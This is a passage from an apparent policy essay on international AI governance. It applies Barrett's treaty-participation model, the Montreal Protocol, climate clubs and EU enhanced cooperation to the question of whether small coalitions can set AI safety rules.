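The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the banking crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no treaty powers. Its members, 24 countries and territories plus the EU and several international bodies, agree on standards, review one another and publish which members are behind. With banking supervisors, it also lists the world's most important banks, which national regulators then require to hold more capital. An AI board could draw up a similar list of developers. But the financial board includes every country where the listed banks have their headquarters, while an AI board without the United States would miss most of the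 leading developers. The day after the Call appeared, President Trump told the UN that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The United States has been more willing to cooperate on testing. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of a network that links its government AI testing body with those of Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network later took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In an early exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method changed the scores. Governments that want a common safety threshold will first have to solve that problem, and the Paris signatories named the network as a way to make results comparable.

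The EU is again pushing for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argues that incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders and will probably recur. The G7 and G20 work by consensus, so the United States, a member of both and the EU's main opponent in this effort, can block an agreement in either group.

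### Why a voluntary treaty stays small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett explained why so few states keep to demanding voluntary agreements. He was writing about pollution, but his model applies to any effort that benefits every state and burdens only the state that makes it. Testing and restraining dangerous AI models partly fits this description.

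In one version of the model, each state receives

bQ − (c/2)q²

where q is its own effort and Q is the total effort of all states. The number b is what each state gains from every unit of effort, whoever makes it, and c sets how quickly the cost of effort rises. Suppose there are 27 identical states, and b and c are both 1.

If each state acts alone, it gains 1 from each unit of its own effort while the cost of each further unit rises, so it stops at an effort of 1. Total effort across the 27 states is then 27, and each ends up with 27 − 0.5 = 26.5. If all 27 cooperate, each counts the gain to everyone and raises its effort to 27. Total effort is then 27 × 27 = 729, the cost to each state is 27²/2 = 364.5, and each ends up with 729 − 364.5 = 364.5.

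If only k states sign a treaty, each member considers the gains of all k members and makes an effort of k, while each outsider still makes an effort of 1. Total effort is k² + (27 − k).

| Members | Total effort | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27 | – | 26.5 |
| 2 | 29 | 27 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 33 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 39 | 31 | 38.5 |
| 27 | 729 | 364.5 | – |

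A member of a four-state treaty gets 31. If it left, it would get 32.5 as an outsider to the remaining three-state treaty, so it leaves. A member of a three-state treaty gets 28.5 and would get the same outside a two-state treaty, so it has no reason to leave. No outsider wants to become the fourth member, since it would fall from 32.5 to 31. The treaty therefore settles at three members.

A member of a treaty of k states gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving. This is zero at three members and grows quickly after that. The gain does not depend on the total number of states, so the stable treaty would still have three members if the world had 200 states.

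The three members raise total effort from 27 to 33, less than 1% of the way to 729. Outsiders gain more from the treaty than members do. Barrett found that larger treaties can hold under other assumptions about costs and benefits, but generally only when cooperation adds little to what states would do alone.

The 20 countries behind the Call don't disprove the model, because signing required almost nothing of them. The model treats all states as identical, but a few countries host nearly all the dangerous AI development, so a group of three could achieve a great deal if its members hosted most of it.

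### What the Montreal negotiators added

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known exception to Barrett's pessimism. It controls chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The protocol began much like the Call for Control. In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed strict worldwide limits on CFCs, and Canada, Switzerland and the United States soon backed a similar approach. The European Community resisted, mainly because Britain, France and Italy wanted to protect their CFC producers, while West Germany and Denmark moved towards stricter limits.

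The final treaty required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to stop importing these chemicals from countries that had not joined. Staying outside therefore meant losing customers, and a company could not avoid the limits by moving its factory to a non-member country and exporting to members from there.

Barrett's numbers illustrate how large the penalty for leaving a treaty must be. In a treaty with all 27 states, one state would gain 312 by leaving, because it would save its own effort while the other 26 kept working. If each of the 26 closed its market to that state, each closure would have to reduce the gain by at least 12. A treaty with four members needs a total penalty of only 1.5.

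The treaty was to take effect only after 11 states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Governments that ratified early therefore knew that they would not bear the costs alone, and that states making up most of the market would have joined by the time the import ban began.

In the model, a minimum-participation clause may not be enough to keep every state in a treaty. Suppose the 27 states agree that their treaty lapses if any one of them stays out. A state that believed this would stay, because its payoff would be 364.5 with the treaty and 26.5 without it. But if it left, the other 26 could each get 339 by going ahead without it, so it has good reason to doubt that they would let the treaty lapse.

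In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits on CFCs to a full phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries, after which China and India joined. In 2009 it became the first treaty that every UN member had ratified.

CFCs were an easier problem than AI. The United States, the largest producer, was pushing for the Montreal Protocol, and its environmental agency estimated that cutting CFCs would repay its cost many times over even if the country acted alone. Companies were also developing substitutes.

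William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) modelled 15 regions that could join a club with a minimum carbon price. Members charged a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, almost no regions joined. With a tariff of a few per cent, nearly all joined when the carbon price was $25 a tonne, but at $100 most stayed out even when tariffs were higher. These results suggest that a penalty can hold a large group together, but only if the rule is fairly modest.

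Neither device transfers easily to AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI systems they could identify. A treaty that took effect only when states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power had joined could not start without the United States. Willing states could close their markets to AI from states that had not joined, but the United States would probably retaliate, as it prepared to do when the EU charged foreign airlines for their emissions. The AI Act avoids part of this difficulty by applying its conditions to companies, so an American company can accept them even though its government objects.

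### Starting small and strict

Researchers who trust in voluntary compliance, such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, often point out that states keep most of their treaty promises. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. A treaty that demands more gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. By this standard, perfect compliance with the Paris declaration would prove little, because leading developers could already switch off their models and most already published some test results.

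*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) concludes that an organisation that wants demanding rules should start with the states that want the most cooperation and admit others later, because one that includes everyone from the start has to set its first rules to suit its least willing members.

In the example, three governments want a strictness of 20, 60 and 80. If all three must agree, their first rule can't be stricter than 40. If the moderate and strict governments start alone, they can agree on 70. The lenient government must then accept 70 or stay outside, and it will join only if the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of the extra strictness. Once inside, it can help loosen the rule only if the group decides by majority.

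The EU grew from six countries, and each newcomer has had to accept its existing law. When Britain joined in 1973, for example, it had to take on a farm policy it disliked. In 1985 five members signed the Schengen Agreement, outside EU law, to remove border checks between them. The EU absorbed the agreement in 1999, and 29 countries now belong to the Schengen area, four of them outside the EU.

Michael Gilligan questioned part of this argument in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). He argued that adding reluctant members weakens a treaty only if every member has to follow the same rule, and that a treaty can instead set different levels for different members. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Different deadlines make less sense for an AI safety rule, because a company could release a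 dangerous model from whichever country had the later deadline.

Schengen also offered travel without border checks, a benefit that members could keep from outsiders. The Paris group has little to withhold. Its members plan to put their non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository, which is good for safety but gives no government a reason to sign. The group might attract new members by sharing confidential test results and early warnings of incidents only among its members, but that would leave everyone else less safe.

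### Tasks that suit a small group

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett later distinguished several kinds of shared problem. Some, like cutting greenhouse gases, depend on everyone's combined effort. Others depend on the single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, for example, everyone is safe. Still others depend on the weakest effort. Smallpox could have returned from any one country that failed to eradicate it.

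AI safety includes all three kinds of problem. Developing a reliable test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is a best-effort problem. If Britain's AI Security Institute develops one, Kenya can use it, so a few capable governments can do this well, and free-riders do no harm. Preventing the release of a dangerous model that anyone can download is closer to a weakest-effort problem. Even if every EU government banned such a release, one company in a country without rules could still put the files online.

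This suggests that a small group should concentrate on evaluation methods, incident reports and trained staff. Its members have more trouble with binding limits on what developers may build. The Paris signatories mostly chose the easier tasks, and their text is vaguest on the harder ones.

### What a small group can cost its bloc

Google and Meta did not sign in Paris, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part without signing. The group includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but no government in it can regulate them in the United States. France, Finland and the Netherlands have power over them mainly because they belong to the EU. If those three agreed with six non-EU governments on an evaluation framework looser than the EU's Code of Practice, companies could cite it to argue for relaxing the Code. However, the Paris signatories promised to build on existing frameworks.

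A member that goes ahead alone can also break EU law. In July 2005 Sweden proposed adding PFOS, a long-lasting chemical used in firefighting foam and stain-resistant coatings, to the UN's Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. EU governments were still discussing a common proposal and had not agreed to include PFOS. The Commission sued, and in April 2010 the Court of Justice found that Sweden had broken its duty of loyal cooperation by splitting the EU's representation. The convention's parties had already added PFOS in May 2009, so Sweden got the listing it sought, and its main penalty was losing the case.

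Finland and its partners did not run that risk with the Call, because it was not binding and the Commission's president signed it. The risk would arise if some EU governments joined Canada's board and voted there on standards for models that the AI Act already covers.

### Enhanced cooperation

Under the EU's enhanced cooperation procedure, at least nine member states can make EU law that applies only to them. The Council must first conclude that the EU as a whole can't reach the goal within a reasonable time. It then authorises the group by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission and with the Parliament's consent. All 27 governments may take part in the discussions, but only members of the group vote. Other member states may join later if they meet the conditions.

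| Subject | Authorised | Participants at the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which country's law governs a divorce | 2010 | 14 | In use since 2012 |
| A single patent | 2011 | 25 | In use since 2023, so far in 18 countries |
| Tax on financial transactions | 2013 | 11 | Never adopted |
| Property of international couples | 2016 | 18 | In use since 2019 |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | 2017 | 20 | At work since 2021, now with 24 countries |

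The financial transaction tax shows that a group of willing states can still fail to agree. The participants had to decide unanimously, but they disagreed about which trades to tax, and Estonia dropped out. The EU also used enhanced cooperation for the €90 billion loan to Ukraine, so that Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia would not share the cost. But the loan also required a change to the EU's long-term budget rules, which all 27 governments must approve, and Viktor Orbán used that requirement to block the loan.

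At least nine EU governments, France and the eight behind the Call, signed one of the two texts of autumn 2026. Nine is the minimum for enhanced cooperation. They could not use it to write stricter rules for AI models, because the AI Act already sets common rules for those models, and a smaller group must respect existing EU law and may not create barriers to trade between members. They could more plausibly use it to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Companies would then face one liability law in the participating countries and up to 18 national ones elsewhere in the EU.

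For military AI, the Council of the EU would have to authorise a smaller group unanimously, so a government that vetoes a common policy could also veto the group. Defence has a separate scheme, permanent structured cooperation, which the Council could launch by qualified majority. It was meant for the members with the strongest armed forces, but every EU country except Malta has joined, and they take most decisions unanimously.
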